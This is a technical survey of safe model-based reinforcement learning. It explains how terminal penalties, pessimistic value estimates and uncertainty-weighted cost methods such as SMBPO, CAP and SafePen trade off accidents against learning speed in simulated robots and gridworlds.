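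The robot has learned to avoid this fall without actually falling. But if the prediction was wrong and the lunge was harmless, the robot may keep avoiding the lunge and never collect the data that would correct the model. If the model instead misses a real danger, the robot lunges and falls. The fall is then added to the store of real data, and the model can improve.

### Accidents that take longer than the rollout

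Even with ten-step rollouts, the penalty can affect actions taken more than ten steps before an accident. When a rollout ends without reaching an unsafe state, the target for its last step includes the critic's estimate for the final state. If that estimate reflects a later crash, the penalty passes back into the rollout. This is bootstrapping, the use of one estimate to train another.

For the braking car, a collision can come up to 40 steps after it has become unavoidable. A rollout that starts 5 steps before the collision reaches it and lowers the values of the states along the way. If another rollout starts 15 steps before the collision, it ends among those states, and their lower values carry the penalty further back. With enough overlapping rollouts, the penalty can spread back all 40 steps.

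The transfer takes time because the target moves values back only one step at a time, and longer rollouts do not shorten this delay. Thomas and colleagues give 0.005 as a typical rate for the slow copy of the critic, which means that the copy closes 0.5% of its gap to the current critic at each update. Moving values back one step therefore takes about 200 updates, and moving them back 40 steps takes roughly 8,000. Janner and colleagues used 20 to 40 updates per real step, so 8,000 updates would take 200 to 400 steps of real experience.

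The rollout length determines which states the agent can imagine, because every rollout starts from a real state. If the car has never been close to a pedestrian at speed, a ten-step rollout may take it past the last point where it could avoid a collision but end well before the collision itself. No other rollout starts closer, so the critic has no crash penalty to propagate back to earlier states. It has to extrapolate from ordinary driving, and its value estimates for the dangerous states may be far too high. The agent may then have to enter the dangerous region in the real environment before it can learn to avoid it. When $H$ is greater than $H^*$, a single rollout can run from the last safe state to the accident.

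Early falls under the random policy provide some of the missing starting states, but a robot that has since learned to run can fall in new ways. A short $H$ also makes the penalty too small if the algorithm uses $H$ in place of $H^*$. However, raising $H$ lets the model's errors accumulate over more steps.

Very short rollouts work surprisingly well for earning reward. Janner and colleagues found that one-step rollouts kept much of MBPO's advantage on the hopper. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) found that a one-step version of MBPO learned as quickly as the original on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection that includes the robots used to test SMBPO. But these experiments measured return, so they do not show that one step is enough to avoid accidents. A one-step rollout from a safe state can include at most the start of an unavoidable fall.

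The same study found that MBPO's advantage did not carry over to the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine. MBPO did worse there than soft actor-critic without a model, and on several tasks it never improved on a random policy. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced the failures to two details of the learned model. It learned states and rewards together without putting them on a common scale, so on one of the failing tasks its predicted rewards collapsed towards zero. It also predicted the change in state rather than the next state, which made its predictions less reliable on these tasks. Imagined transitions made up most of each training batch, so the critic learned these errors. Correcting both details let MBPO beat soft actor-critic on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed. Variants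 that filter out uncertain predictions had the same fault until it was corrected in the same way.

SMBPO also learns states and rewards together, so it may share this weakness. Its experiments were all on Gym tasks and could not have revealed the problem. If the predicted rewards collapsed, the penalty would remain, because it does not come from the reward model. An agent that predicts no reward for moving but a full penalty for falling might learn to stand still.

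### A guarantee for pessimistic agents

Lemma 3.1 assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. To allow for an imperfect model, Thomas and colleagues consider a model that predicts a set $\hat T(s,a)$ of possible next states. They call the model calibrated if this set contains the true next state for every state and action. A model that always predicts the set of all states would be calibrated but useless for choosing actions.

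The agent then values each action by the worst outcome in the set. The corresponding update, which the paper names the Bellmin operator, replaces $Q(s,a)$ with $\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\,w(s,a)$, where $w$ is the value of the worst predicted next state:

$$w(s,a)=\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\;\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The update follows the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, but it uses a reward $\tilde r$ that includes the terminal cost, and it takes a minimum over the predicted set instead of an average over next states.

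Repeating this update converges to the same Q function, whatever the starting values. Suppose two Q functions differ by at most $\delta$ for any state and action. Their maxima over actions then differ by at most $\delta$, and so do the minima over next states. The reward term is the same for both, so after multiplying by $\gamma$, the updated functions differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a difference of 100 shrinks to about 0.004 or less after 1,000 updates. An update with this property is called a contraction, and the function it converges to, $\underline Q^*$, gives the pessimistic value of each action.

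If the model is calibrated, the pessimistic value never exceeds the true optimal value of the penalised task, $\tilde Q^*$. This can be shown by updating two copies of the same Q function, one with the true dynamics and the other with the Bellmin operator. The predicted set of next states contains the true one, so the minimum value over that set cannot exceed the true next state's value. The pessimistic copy therefore never rises above the other after any number of updates.

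Theorem 3.1 uses this to identify states in which the agent will act safely. Let $C$ be large enough for Lemma 3.1. If some action in state $s$ satisfies

$$\underline Q^*(s,a)\ge\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

then the action with the highest pessimistic value in that state is safe. The right-hand side is the return from earning the lowest reward for ever. By the choice of $C$, every unsafe action has a true value below this threshold, and its pessimistic value can only be lower. An action that reaches the threshold must therefore be safe, and so must the action with the highest pessimistic value.

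The agent can check this condition using only one-step predictions, without knowing the true dynamics or which states are irrecoverable. With rewards from 0 to 1, the threshold is zero. Close to familiar data, the predicted sets may be small enough for a careful gait to have a pessimistic value of, say, 40. Far from the data, a calibrated set has to be wide. If it includes a fall for every action, all the values may be negative, in which case the theorem does not apply. Thomas and colleagues consider it plausible that the condition holds for states in the store of real data, but they do not prove it.

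The theorem also covers only one action at a time. Suppose the best action has a pessimistic value of 0.5 and an immediate reward of 1. The best pessimistic value in the next state may then be as low as $(0.5-1)/0.99$, or about −0.51, which is below the threshold. The next state is safe, but the action the agent takes there could be unsafe. For the agent to stay safe throughout an episode, the condition must hold in every state it visits. With an exact model, the condition holds automatically because every safe state has an action that reaches the threshold.

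### Where the working algorithm departs from the theorem

In SMBPO, one randomly chosen network predicts each imagined step, and minimising the squared error pulls the critic towards the average target rather than the minimum over predicted states. Thomas and colleagues report that averaging worked better in their experiments, probably because taking the minimum was too cautious and hampered exploration.

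Averaging the networks' predictions can lead to a different action than taking the minimum. Suppose that six of seven networks predict that a lunge leaves the robot upright in a state worth 60, while the seventh predicts a fall with a one-off penalty of 20. The lunge earns an immediate reward of 1, and $\gamma=0.99$. Its average value is 49 and its minimum is −19. If a cautious step is worth 30, only the agent that averages will lunge. For that agent to prefer the cautious step, the penalty would have to exceed 155, although the formula requires only 10.6 for rewards from 0 to 1 and a horizon of 10. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates does not fix this, because it guards against errors in the critics rather than in the model.

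*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) shows that switching randomly between networks can also make the imagined world look more random than the real one, because disagreement between the networks accumulates along the rollout. This may add some imagined falls, but not in the controlled way that the theorem requires.

The ensemble is also not known to be calibrated. Thomas and colleagues suggest using the networks' mean predictions as the set of possible next states. When states are continuous, the true next state will almost never exactly match any of these few predictions, so each prediction would need a region around it wide enough to cover its error.

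The networks' estimates of their errors may be a poor guide to that width. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested four learned models of robot dynamics on four held-out trajectories of 400 steps each. The models' average error was between ten and ten thousand times their average predicted standard deviation. The test was small, and it concerned the noise predicted by the networks rather than their disagreement with one another. But overconfidence of any kind is dangerous here, because it can lead to collisions even when the plan looked safe (*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, 2026).

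*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) describes calibration as a very common assumption in theoretical work and notes that one-step predictions from neural networks can be recalibrated. One method is conformal prediction. An engineer sets aside some real transitions, measures the model's error on each, and draws a region around every new prediction wide enough to cover, say, 99% of those errors. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses such regions to check, at a chosen confidence level, whether a system will stay safe for a given number of steps.

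This is still weaker than the theorem's assumption, which allows no misses. The 99% figure also holds only if new transitions resemble those set aside, but a policy that keeps changing will visit new states. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adjusts the region as data arrive. It concludes that guaranteeing zero failures would require complete knowledge of the dynamics, which is impossible in many settings.

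SMBPO's policy is also random, whereas the theorem concerns an agent that always takes the highest-value action. Soft actor-critic pushes the policy towards probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, so an unsafe action becomes unlikely but never impossible. If there are two possible actions and their Q values differ by $10\alpha$, the agent picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. Over 1,000 such choices, the chance of at least one mistake is 4.4%. The reward for randomness also changes the return from staying upright, which the formula for $C$ does not account for.

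Theorem 3.1 supports SMBPO's basic design by showing that a large enough penalty and sufficiently cautious one-step predictions can keep an agent safe, but it does not guarantee that SMBPO itself is safe. In experiments, SMBPO reduced violations such as falls but did not eliminate them.

Dyna-SAuR, a more recent method introduced by Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, trains a separate policy on imagined rollouts to correct unsafe actions. The policy receives a reward of 1 for each safe step. If the robot fails or enters a region where the model is too uncertain, the policy receives a one-off penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the rollout ends. The researchers report at least a hundredfold reduction in training failures compared with established safe methods, on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-legged walker, but they state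 that the method gives no rigorous guarantees.

### Recognising an unsafe state

In a real environment, a sensor or a person can report an accident. An imagined state is a list of predicted numbers, so the designer has to supply a function that labels each one safe or unsafe. For a walking robot, the function might compare the body's height and tilt with fixed limits. It doesn't have to recognise irrecoverable states, because the critic learns to assign them low values.

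The function that identifies unsafe states can use only quantities that the model predicts. Thomas and colleagues removed contact forces from the ant's and humanoid's observations because they are difficult to model. Without those forces, a rule limiting impact force could not apply to imagined states. Small prediction errors near a limit can also make an unsafe state look safe. If a fall means a body height below 70 cm, a prediction that is 2 cm too high makes a fall at 69 cm look like a safe state at 71 cm.

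Dyna-SAuR also needs the designer to define failure in advance. Other methods learn what is unsafe, but most of them still need correct labels for the states they visit, as Pflueger and Everett (2025) point out in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*. Several also commit safety violations while they learn.

Pflueger and Everett instead test whether an action can be undone. Their method assumes that an agent can never leave an unsafe state. It simulates the proposed action, then searches for a sequence of actions that returns the agent close to its previous state. If the search succeeds and the previous state was safe, the new one must be safe too. The test also excludes irrecoverable states, which by definition have no route back to safety.

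In a simulation of a robot among 15 obstacles, using 300,000 trajectories of ten steps, this test never accepted an unsafe state but rejected many safe ones. When the robot had to return very close to its previous state, the test disagreed with the true safety rule 264,064 times. Doubling the permitted distance from that state cut this to 27,974. The method needs a simulator accurate enough to reveal accidents, which an agent that learns its dynamics from scratch does not have. It would also reject harmless actions that are irreversible.

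Another option is to train a network to recognise failures in imagined states. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that must not spill a bottle. A learned model predicts the result of a short sequence of actions, and the network estimates the probability of a spill at each step. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, a backup controller takes over. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from labelled examples.

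In SMBPO, such a network could replace the hand-written function, but its mistakes would pass directly into the critic. If it failed to detect some kinds of spill, the imagined rollouts would not penalise them, and the policy could learn to prefer the actions that cause them. The conformal threshold would not reliably prevent this, because training would move the policy away from the situations in the labelled examples.

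## What a heavier penalty does to reward and learning

In experiments, agents with heavier penalties often learn more slowly, and some never learn the task. This doesn't contradict the proof in *Safe Value Functions* that a larger penalty does no harm, because the proof concerns only the best policy, not how long an agent takes to find it.

Suppose a robot already has a slow gait that earns a reward of 50 and could learn a fast one that earns 100. An expert never falls with the fast gait, so the fast gait is its best choice under any penalty. But a beginner falls in 20% of attempts. If a fall earns $-P$, an attempt earns $0.8\times100-0.2P$ on average, which is less than 50 once $P$ exceeds 150. More generally, the fast gait looks better only if the robot falls in less than a fraction $50/(100+P)$ of its attempts. That is 4.5% for a penalty of 1,000 and 0.5% for a penalty of 10,000. If the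 robot can reach that fall rate only by practising the fast gait, it will stay with the slow one.

Practising in a learned model spares the robot real falls, but imagined falls carry the same penalty and lower the critic's estimates in the same way.

### Three experiments that vary the penalty

SMBPO normally calculates the terminal cost $C$ from the observed rewards. In a separate experiment, Thomas and colleagues fixed $C$ at different values and tracked return and violations during training. With a larger $C$, SMBPO committed substantially fewer violations but took longer to earn the same reward. The paper reports these results only as curves and does not quantify either effect in its text. It attributes the slower learning to more cautious exploration, but the experiment varied only $C$, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from others.

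The proof in *Safe Value Functions* does not fully cover SMBPO, because SMBPO uses soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for randomness. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the result to agents rewarded in this way. A large enough penalty brings their policy as close as desired to the solution of the constrained problem, though with a weaker guarantee of safety. In theory, a heavier penalty therefore does no lasting harm here either, which again suggests that the harm arises during learning.

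Nangue Tasse and colleagues ran a similar test in a small grid world, where an agent has to walk around a wall to a goal without stepping into lava. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step gives −0.1. With probability 0.25, a random move replaces the one the agent chose. They varied the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0 and averaged 70 runs of 10,000 episodes each. With small penalties, the final policies were unsafe, and their episodes were short because they ended in the lava. With large penalties, the agent needed more steps to settle on a policy. These results are also presented as curves, on a normalised scale. A penalty that the agent estimated during training gave a good balance between failures and learning time.

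This agent used Q-learning, storing a separate value for every action in every square, and had no neural network or learned model. The slowdown therefore cannot come from network errors or from falls that a model wrongly predicts.

Random slips are a plausible explanation. Each update moves the stored value 10% of the way to the latest target. Suppose an action beside the lava has a 1 in 16 chance of ending in it, because a slip picks one of four directions. With an accident penalty of 5, a single accident lowers the action's value by about 0.5, five times the per-step penalty. The value then fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.28, compared with 0.06 for an accident penalty of 1. This makes it harder for the agent to tell whether a route one step longer is worth taking.

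Because of the slips, a heavier penalty can also change which route is best. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues made slips more likely, the agent estimated a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. It still failed more often because it started right next to the lava. The proof that a larger penalty is harmless applies only when the agent can avoid accidents altogether.

A third experiment, from *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), penalises an agent only when its total cost in an episode exceeds a budget. The penalty is $\lambda$ times that total. The agent's state includes the cost so far, so its actions can depend on how much of the budget is left.

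They tested fixed values of $\lambda$ on an 8-by-8 grid with 18 pits. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, each step subtracts 1, and crossing a pit adds between 1 and 1.5 to a separate cost, which has a limit of 2. Setting $\lambda$ to 1, 5 or 10 worked well, while 0.001 made little difference compared with no penalty. On a simulated highway, where the cost measures time spent speeding in the rightmost lane, they identify only $\lambda=1$ as a good choice. The evidence is again a set of curves, averaged over five runs.

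The scale of the rewards may explain the difference, although the paper doesn't test this. On the grid, crossing two pits with $\lambda=10$ incurs a penalty of 20 to 30, far less than the reward at the goal. On the highway, the reward for driving fast is only 0.4 per step, so the same $\lambda$ produces a larger penalty relative to the reward. The scale of the cost also matters. In a grid world with holes, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) lowered the cost of falling into a hole and then needed a larger penalty weight to get similar results.

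Here a heavier penalty also changes the best policy. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, the best policy stops exceeding the limit in any episode, which is stricter than a limit on average cost. To avoid this, the algorithm of Jiang and colleagues starts with $\lambda=2$ and reduces it by 5% whenever the highest cost in a recent batch of episodes is below the limit. It stops reducing $\lambda$ after 58 reductions, when the value is near 0.1. They acknowledge that the starting value and the minimum may both need tuning for each task.

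### Why agents become too cautious

An agent that avoids danger also stops collecting data near it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) showed the resulting caution in constrained policy optimization, which uses a cost limit instead of a fixed penalty. Tightening the limit made the agent fail less often but act more conservatively. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and did not move.

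According to the paper, the agent becomes cautious because its early failures teach it to stay in a narrow region of states, where it never finds out that it could do better. The experiment shows that the agent is more cautious when the limit is tighter, but it does not prove that early failures are the reason. In another test, the researchers reset a Q-learning agent during training, a known way of making an agent explore again after it has learned too much from its first experiences. The resets led to significantly more failures.

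Some researchers avoid the problem by starting with a competent policy. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with soft actor-critic agents whose reward falls by 1 or 1,000 for each violation. For a quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, these agents started from a policy that could already follow a path, because they might otherwise have explored poorly at first. This gives the agents a better start, but a heavy penalty can still discourage them from trying anything riskier.

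Large penalties may also distort the critic. Suppose the critic values an action at 100, but the action leads to a fall and its target is −139, as in the hopper example with a penalty of 142. The error is 239. Training on squared errors adjusts the network in proportion to each error, so this one transition has as much influence as about 120 others with errors of 2. If the penalty is ten times larger, it has as much influence as about 750 of them, or three times the rest of a batch of 256. The correction can also lower the estimates for similar states that are safe.

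*CSPO* (2026) warns of this kind of instability, arguing that penalty methods often need large coefficients, which can make the updates noisier and the agent overly conservative. None of the three experiments above isolates this effect.

*AGILE* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that a penalty should match the scale of the critic's values. It compared two penalties for failed episodes in training a humanoid robot to stand up, one hand-tuned and one based on the critic's value estimates. Over five training runs, the value-based penalty led to fewer failures and more consistent results, and the same setting worked for all of the paper's tasks. The comparison doesn't show why the hand-tuned penalty did worse.

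False alarms are another problem in model-based learning, because a heavier penalty means that fewer of them are enough to deter the agent from a harmless action. In the earlier example with seven networks, a penalty of 155 deters the agent from lunging if one network wrongly predicts a fall. A penalty of 1,000 deters it if falls are wrongly predicted in 3% of cases, and a penalty of 10,000 does so at only 0.3%.

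This mechanism is also only a proposal. The closest evidence is that SMBPO worked better with averaged predictions than with the worst-case prediction, but Thomas and colleagues did not test whether excessive caution explained the difference. Methods that deliberately inflate predicted cost where the model is uncertain face the same risk, so some adjust the uncertainty weight $\kappa$ during training.

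The agent may also do nothing because that is the best behaviour it has found. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes robot policies that stopped in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. The robot's reward for matching a commanded speed was $\exp(-e^2/\sigma^2)$, where $e$ is the error in speed and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward drops as the error grows.

If, for illustration, the commanded speed is 1 m/s and $\sigma=0.5$ m/s, standing still earns 0.02 per step and shuffling forward at 0.2 m/s earns 0.08. Full speed earns 1, but a robot that has never crossed the obstacle has no experience of earning that reward. A gain of 0.06 per step does not justify even a small risk of falling. With this reward alone, the robot never crossed the hardest terrain, so the researchers added a bonus for any forward speed within a certain range of the command.

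*RLVP* (2026) tested the extreme case, in which an agent receives penalties but no reward for completing its task. Task success fell to zero in every run, which the paper calls the "inaction trap", while agents trained without penalties continued to make progress. In most safety problems the agent also earns a task reward, but early in training it may earn so little that it receives almost nothing but penalties.

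### When falling over pays

The effect of a penalty also depends on what the agent gives up when an episode ends. Suppose that a robot receives a bonus $b$ for each step it stays upright, and that it falls after $T$ steps. Its discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t b=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}-\gamma^T\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The second is a one-off penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$, applied at the time of the fall. An alive bonus of $b$ is therefore equivalent to a terminal cost of $C=b$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a bonus of 1 per step acts as a penalty of 100 for falling.

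Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus from their tasks, but they also ran MBPO with the bonus restored as a comparison. In theory, this is the same as SMBPO with $C$ fixed at the size of the bonus, although a neural network may not learn equally well from the two versions.

If the agent instead receives a penalty of $c$ at each step, ending the episode earns a hidden reward of $c/(1-\gamma)$. With $c=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this reward is 10, which cancels out a penalty of 10 for a fall. In a simple example without discounting from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, each step carries a penalty of 1, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state is one step away. Without an extra penalty, the best policy is to enter the unsafe state. The agent prefers the goal only if the penalty for the unsafe state is more than 2.

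Up to a point, a heavier penalty may speed up learning on walking tasks without an alive bonus. In these tasks, the robot loses a little reward for the torques it applies. If standing still loses 0.05 per step, it is worth −5 in total with $\gamma=0.99$, while falling with $C=0$ is worth 0. A robot that has not yet learned to move forward therefore does better by falling. A one-off penalty of 10 for falling would make staying upright the better choice, which could give the robot more time to learn to walk.

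Penalties for other things, such as jerky movement, can have the opposite effect if they outweigh the reward for ordinary steps. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent adjusted the training of a four-legged robot over many runs. With aggressive penalties, training collapsed immediately, and every episode ended with the robot's body touching the ground. Moderate penalties produced the best runs of the basic algorithm. The robot may have learned to fall quickly to escape further penalties, or it may have failed to learn to walk for another reason. The runs were not a controlled comparison, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

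Designers often prevent the problem by keeping the total reward positive. *HuMBLE* (2026) adds a constant reward for every step that a humanoid robot survives, to discourage it from ending episodes early and to offset negative terms. *AGILE* also used a virtual harness to hold up a simulated humanoid early in training, fading it out over the first 2,000 iterations. With the harness, the robot got through the initial phase of negative rewards faster and reached a higher final reward.

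The definition of a fall also affects reward. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) trained simulated robots with many different bodies and ended an episode when the torso dropped below a set height. It varied this threshold from 0 (no termination for falls) to 0.5, then tested all the robots at 0.2. One family of bodies earned a reward of 2.43 per step after training with a threshold of 0.2, but only 1.45 after training without termination, probably because robots that don't restart after a fall spend much of their training on the floor.

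A second family averaged only 1.47 with the strictest threshold. Most of the shortfall came from ten bodies whose episodes ended while they were still dropping from their starting position. Without those ten, the average was 2.01. The threshold made less difference for a third family, with rewards between 2.09 and 2.65.

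## Allowing for errors in the learned model

A penalty on predicted accidents cannot prevent those that the model fails to predict. Even rare errors of this kind matter, because the search for the best plan tends to select plans that look safe only because of them. Wang and colleagues treat the wrong prediction and the resulting choice of an unsafe plan as separate faults.

A cost limit doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent considers 20 fast gaits, each with a true cost of 12. The model's estimate of each cost has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2. Any one gait then has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 does. If fast gaits earn more than slow ones, the agent will choose a gait that breaks the limit.

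The agent could add the same safety margin to every cost estimate. With a margin of 6, the chance that any of the 20 fast gaits passes is below 0.1%. But a slow gait with a true cost of 5, well within the limit, now passes only 31% of the time. A better margin would be large where the model is likely to be wrong and small elsewhere. Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP), the method of Ma and colleagues, works this way.

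### From model error to true cost

Let $T$ be the true dynamics and $\hat T$ the learned model, and let $V_c(s)$ be the expected discounted cost of following a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in the real environment. If the first $j$ transitions of a trajectory come from the model and the rest from the real environment, its expected cost is the true cost $J_c(\pi)$ when $j=0$ and approaches the model's prediction $\hat J_c(\pi)$ as $j$ grows.

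Going from $j$ to $j+1$ replaces a single real transition with an imagined one. This changes the expected cost by $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the difference between the average of $V_c$ over the true next states and its average over the predicted ones. Adding up all these changes gives

$$J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}V_c(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}V_c(s')\big)\Big]$$

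The outer average runs over imagined rollouts, which the agent can generate. It doesn't know the difference inside the sum, but it can bound it. If each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, then $V_c$ lies between 0 and $B=c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Let $e(s,a)$ be the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. The difference is then at most $B\,e(s,a)$, so

$$J_c(\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma B\,e(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

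Ma and colleagues prove this for a more general measure of model error. If the agent has an estimate $u(s,a)$ that is never smaller than $e(s,a)$, it can plan with the inflated cost $c+\gamma Bu$. Any policy whose inflated cost in the model is within the limit $d$ also has a true cost within $d$.

For example, suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so $B=1$. The robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but the model predicts that it never falls, so the predicted cost is zero. With $\gamma=0.99$, the inflated cost is 0.0099 per step, or 0.99 in total, while the true total is about 0.50. The bound is higher than the true cost because the penalty continues in the model after a real robot would have fallen.

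### The guarantee for small environments

In an environment with finite numbers of states and actions, $|S|$ and $|A|$, the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state. Let $n(s,a)$ be that count, let $K$ be the number of training episodes and let $\delta$ be the probability of failure that the designer accepts. Ma and colleagues set

$$u(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4K|S||A|}{\delta}}$$

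and prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent computes during training respects the limit. The factor $K$ comes from dividing the accepted probability of failure equally among the episodes.

The guarantee holds only if the cost is bounded and the inflated problem has a solution in every episode. It doesn't cover the random policy that collects the first data. It also applies to expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed the limit.

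The penalty is too large to use in practice, even in a small environment. For a grid with 64 squares, four actions and 30 episodes, with $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives $u=10.3/\sqrt{n}$. A share of probability cannot exceed 1, so the estimate is uninformative until the agent has tried an action more than 100 times in the same square. With $\gamma=0.99$ and costs of up to 1, the penalty is $99u$ per step, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100 million tries of every action in every square. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the inflated problem may have no solution.

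### A smaller penalty that adapts

The experiments therefore use the inflated cost $c+\kappa u$, where the uncertainty weight $\kappa$ replaces $\gamma B$ and $u$ is a rougher estimate. In a gridworld, $u$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Counting is impossible when states are continuous. For a robot whose state is a list of numbers, CAP trains an ensemble of five networks of the same kind as MBPO's. It combines each network's predicted standard deviations into one number and uses the largest of the five as $u$. When the agent receives only images, CAP instead uses the variance among the ensemble's predictions of the next internal state, multiplied by a large constant to bring it to a similar scale.

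Neither number is a proven upper limit on the model's error. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* found that predicted standard deviations can be far too small. A larger $\kappa$ can correct an estimate that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but it can't help where the networks' predictions are wrong and their estimated uncertainty is low.

CAP adjusts $\kappa$ after each episode by comparing the observed cost with the limit:

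$$\kappa\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\kappa+\alpha\,(J_c^{\text{observed}}-d)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how quickly $\kappa$ changes. The update rule resembles the one for a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, but $\kappa$ corrects the cost estimate, while $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters relative to reward.

In an invented example of this rule, the limit is 10, $\alpha=0.1$, and $u$ adds up to 4 over an episode. The agent always lets its inflated cost reach the limit, so its predicted cost is $10-4\kappa$. At first the model underestimates the true cost by 8. After the fourth episode, new data reduce this error to 2.

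| Episode | κ | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 3.4 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 2.9 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1.32 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

The first four episodes break the limit because the rule raises $\kappa$ only after a real violation. Once the model improves, $\kappa$ falls and the agent can use more of its budget. If the robot then reached unfamiliar ground and the model underestimated the cost by 8 again, the next episode would cost about 15. The theorem no longer applies, since the rule doesn't guarantee that the penalty stays above the model's true error.

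If the limit is zero, the observed cost can never be below it, so $\kappa$ can rise but never fall. A designer who wants no accidents therefore gets an agent that can only become more cautious about uncertainty, although $u$ may shrink as data accumulate.

### Fixed and adaptive weights compared

Ma and colleagues first tested CAP on 100 randomly generated 8-by-8 gridworlds, in which 20% of moves slipped in a random direction. In each of 30 rounds, the agent collected 500 samples, updated its model and solved for a new policy. With an adaptive $\kappa$, it never computed a policy that broke the limit, and its average return was 0.494. With $\kappa=0$, the return was 0.50, but on average 10.2 of the 30 policies broke the limit. Fixing $\kappa$ at 0.1 reduced that average to 0.7 and lowered the return to 0.454.

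From the second round on, the average cost over all gridworlds was within the limit for every fixed weight $\kappa$. The violations occurred in individual gridworlds where $\kappa$ was too small.

The experiment is better evidence for the feedback rule than for the theorem, which Ma and colleagues say it confirms. The agent used $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$, and the theorem would require a $\kappa$ of about 1,000, far above the values of 0 to 0.1 in the fixed-weight tests. In the appendix, they explain an unusually high return in the first round by saying that the initial policy may break the limit, which is hard to reconcile with zero violations unless the count excludes that round.

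They also tested the method on two harder tasks. For the half-cheetah, the cost was its speed, and the limit was half the average speed of an unconstrained expert. In Car-Racing, the agent drove using overhead images of the track. Each step in which a wheel skidded added 1 to the cost, and the limit was zero. The returns and costs below are averages over the last ten episodes.

| κ | HalfCheetah return | Cost (limit 152) | Violating episodes out of 100 | Car-Racing return | Cost (limit 0) | Violating episodes out of 200 |
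|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

With $\kappa$ at 0 or 0.1, the agent broke the limit in most episodes of both tasks. With $\kappa=10$, it learned almost nothing. It also skidded in more episodes than with $\kappa=1$, perhaps because the uncertainty term was so large that it outweighed the predicted skids.

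On both tasks, fixing $\kappa$ at 1 led to fewer violations than adapting it. On HalfCheetah, the adaptive weight also started at 1, and adjusting it through feedback then increased return by a third, with an average of 1.7 violating episodes. That is a good trade when a violation means running slightly too fast, but it would be a poor one if each violation were a collision. On Car-Racing, the adaptive agent achieved more than three times the return of the agent with $\kappa=1$, but skidded in three times as many episodes.

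### Checking the risk before each trial

CAP can detect that its penalty is too small only after violations occur on the real system. *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) presents SafePen, a method that adjusts the penalty before the policy is run on the real system.

The learned model is a Gaussian process, which predicts from similar past observations and becomes less certain far from them. For each step of an episode, it predicts a bell-shaped distribution over states, from which the algorithm calculates the probability $q_t$ that the state is safe. The product of these probabilities, $Q$, estimates the chance that the whole episode is safe. Over 25 steps, a $Q$ of 0.9 requires an average $q_t$ of about 0.996. When the model is less certain, its predictions spread more widely, which usually puts more probability on unsafe states near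 a limit and lowers $Q$.

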